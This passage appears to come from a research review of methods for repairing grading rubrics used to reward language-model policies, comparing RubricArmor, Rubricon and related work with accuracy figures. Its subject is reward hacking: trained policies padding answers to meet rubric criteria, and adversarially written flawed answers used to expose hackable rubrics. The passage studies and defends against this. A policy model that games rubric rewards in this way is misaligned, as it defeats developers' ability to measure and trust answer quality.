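With the method, called RubricArmor, the preferred answer in a pair got the higher rubric score 77.09% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them. On one set of difficult chat questions, repairs based only on these descriptions made the rubrics worse than leaving them alone.

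Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about gaming is indirect. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, a rival method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of a reference model without using a rubric. After a correction for length, RubricArmor had the higher win rate, at 33.64% compared with 31.89%.

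These runs may have been too mild a test of RubricArmor. Three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 give only about 47 updates, while the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run began after update 250. Even the unrepaired rubrics improved AlpacaEval win rates for all three policies, so RubricArmor had no reversal to prevent.

### Would full marks guarantee a good answer?

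*Rubric Armor* looks for flawed answers that get full marks. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* recommends that rubric writers check whether such answers are possible. It calls a rubric hackable if a poor response could easily get full marks. One example is a rubric that awards points for listing at least ten advantages and ten disadvantages without checking whether they are relevant or repeated. A better rubric, for study tips, requires each tip to be distinct and to include a concrete example of how to use it.

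This question is useful but too narrow for coverage gaming. Response B never gets full marks, because it doesn't say to see a doctor today, yet it still beats Response A. A rubric can let a worse answer outscore a better one, which is what matters in GRPO, even if every answer with full marks is excellent. Padding is also hard to fix with the kind of repair that RubricArmor makes. If the attacker submits a bloated answer, the obvious fix is to add a criterion against bloat, but something close to that failed in Ryu and colleagues' experiment.

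Another of the guide's measures comes closer to the problem by calculating the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. Five simulated experts decide which criteria are core. If they chose the doctor and the warning signs in the baby rubric, the share would be 78%, because a response without the warning signs keeps 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Across 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional and computing tasks, the average was 95%. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be compared with the simulated experts' ratings, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria.

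Language models apply such checks unevenly. The guide's researchers made 720 faulty versions of the 60 expert rubrics by planting defects in them. In 480 of these versions, half of the criteria had the defect. For those 480, the researchers correctly identified which of eight defects they had planted 75.0% of the time by comparing 17 measures of the text with those of the original rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the defect after reading the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

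The comparison favours the text measures, because they had access to the original rubric and Claude did not. A developer with a new rubric has no clean original either, and so can't expect 75.0% accuracy in practice. But Claude tends to find fault with sound rubrics, so a developer who let such a model decide what to rewrite would end up changing many good criteria.

The planted hackable defects, such as rewarding keywords or length, were also crude. A medical rubric with 30 legitimate facts and no criterion against padding may look sound on all of these measures. The guide leaves to future work the decisive experiment of training policies on clean and corrupted rubrics and comparing what they learn.

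### Using item statistics to choose repairs

Reading a rubric may raise suspicion of some faults, but confirming them requires scoring responses. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies a version of the same taxonomy to medical benchmarks, includes one such fault called low signal, where a rubric gives nearly equal scores to answers of substantially different quality.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing item statistics in rubric repair. It calculates a criterion's strong–weak edge, which is its pass rate among responses from a strong model minus its pass rate among responses from a weak one. This is the classical discrimination index, except that it groups responses by the known strength of the model that wrote them instead of by their rubric total, so it avoids the circularity of an item-total correlation.

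The pipeline generates five draft rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, adds missing criteria, and deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. It also deletes criteria that a model flags as ones an evasive answer could meet. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how well each version ranked responses compared with rubrics written by experts.

| Stage | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
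|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 |
| Draft with the highest average edge | 0.364 |
| After adding criteria from other drafts and from the prompt | 0.362 |
| After adding criteria that catch deliberately bad answers | 0.388 |
| After adding criteria for omissions | 0.395 |
| After deleting suspect criteria | 0.408 |

Selecting a draft by discrimination helped very little. Writing bad answers and adding criteria to catch them helped most, which agrees with the results for RubricArmor. Deletion helped moderately, but it combined the statistic with the check for evasive answers, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement.

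The statistic is also computed from only five strong responses and three weak ones. If both models meet a criterion half the time, its edge will fall below −0.10 by chance in about 38% of cases, even with a perfectly consistent judge. Many deletions of borderline criteria could therefore be mistakes.

A policy trained on the finished rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from RRD, a rival method that already filters criteria with a similar statistic. This is weak evidence about the statistic itself. HealthBench scores answers against physicians' criteria, so the result also doesn't show whether the policy padded less. The higher score might even come from more padding if the strong model writes longer answers than the weak one.

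A different choice of groups would suit coverage gaming better. Developers could train a policy until it pads its answers, then compare them with the untrained model's on prompts where rubric-free judges prefer the untrained answer. They could start by checking the criteria that the padded answers meet more often, and perhaps rewrite them, for example to require a specific action instead of a mention. Rewriting would also be safer than deletion for criteria on which the judge is inconsistent. RAR² can only keep or drop such a criterion, even when it asks for the most important advice.

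FORK could supply data for this with little extra work, since it already records the precision of every rollout. A criterion met mostly by imprecise rollouts is worth reviewing, although precision isn't fully independent because necessity depends on the rubric. Nobody appears to have tried either comparison.

Item correlations could improve Rubric Dropout as well. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same habit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. They also grouped criteria by how strongly their verdicts correlated, using recorded verdicts for eight science prompts. After ordinary dropout, a dropped criterion had an average correlation of 0.41 with its closest remaining match, and grouping by verdicts reduced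 this to 0.07. They built and tested these groups on the same verdicts, so 0.07 is a best case, and they have not trained a policy this way.
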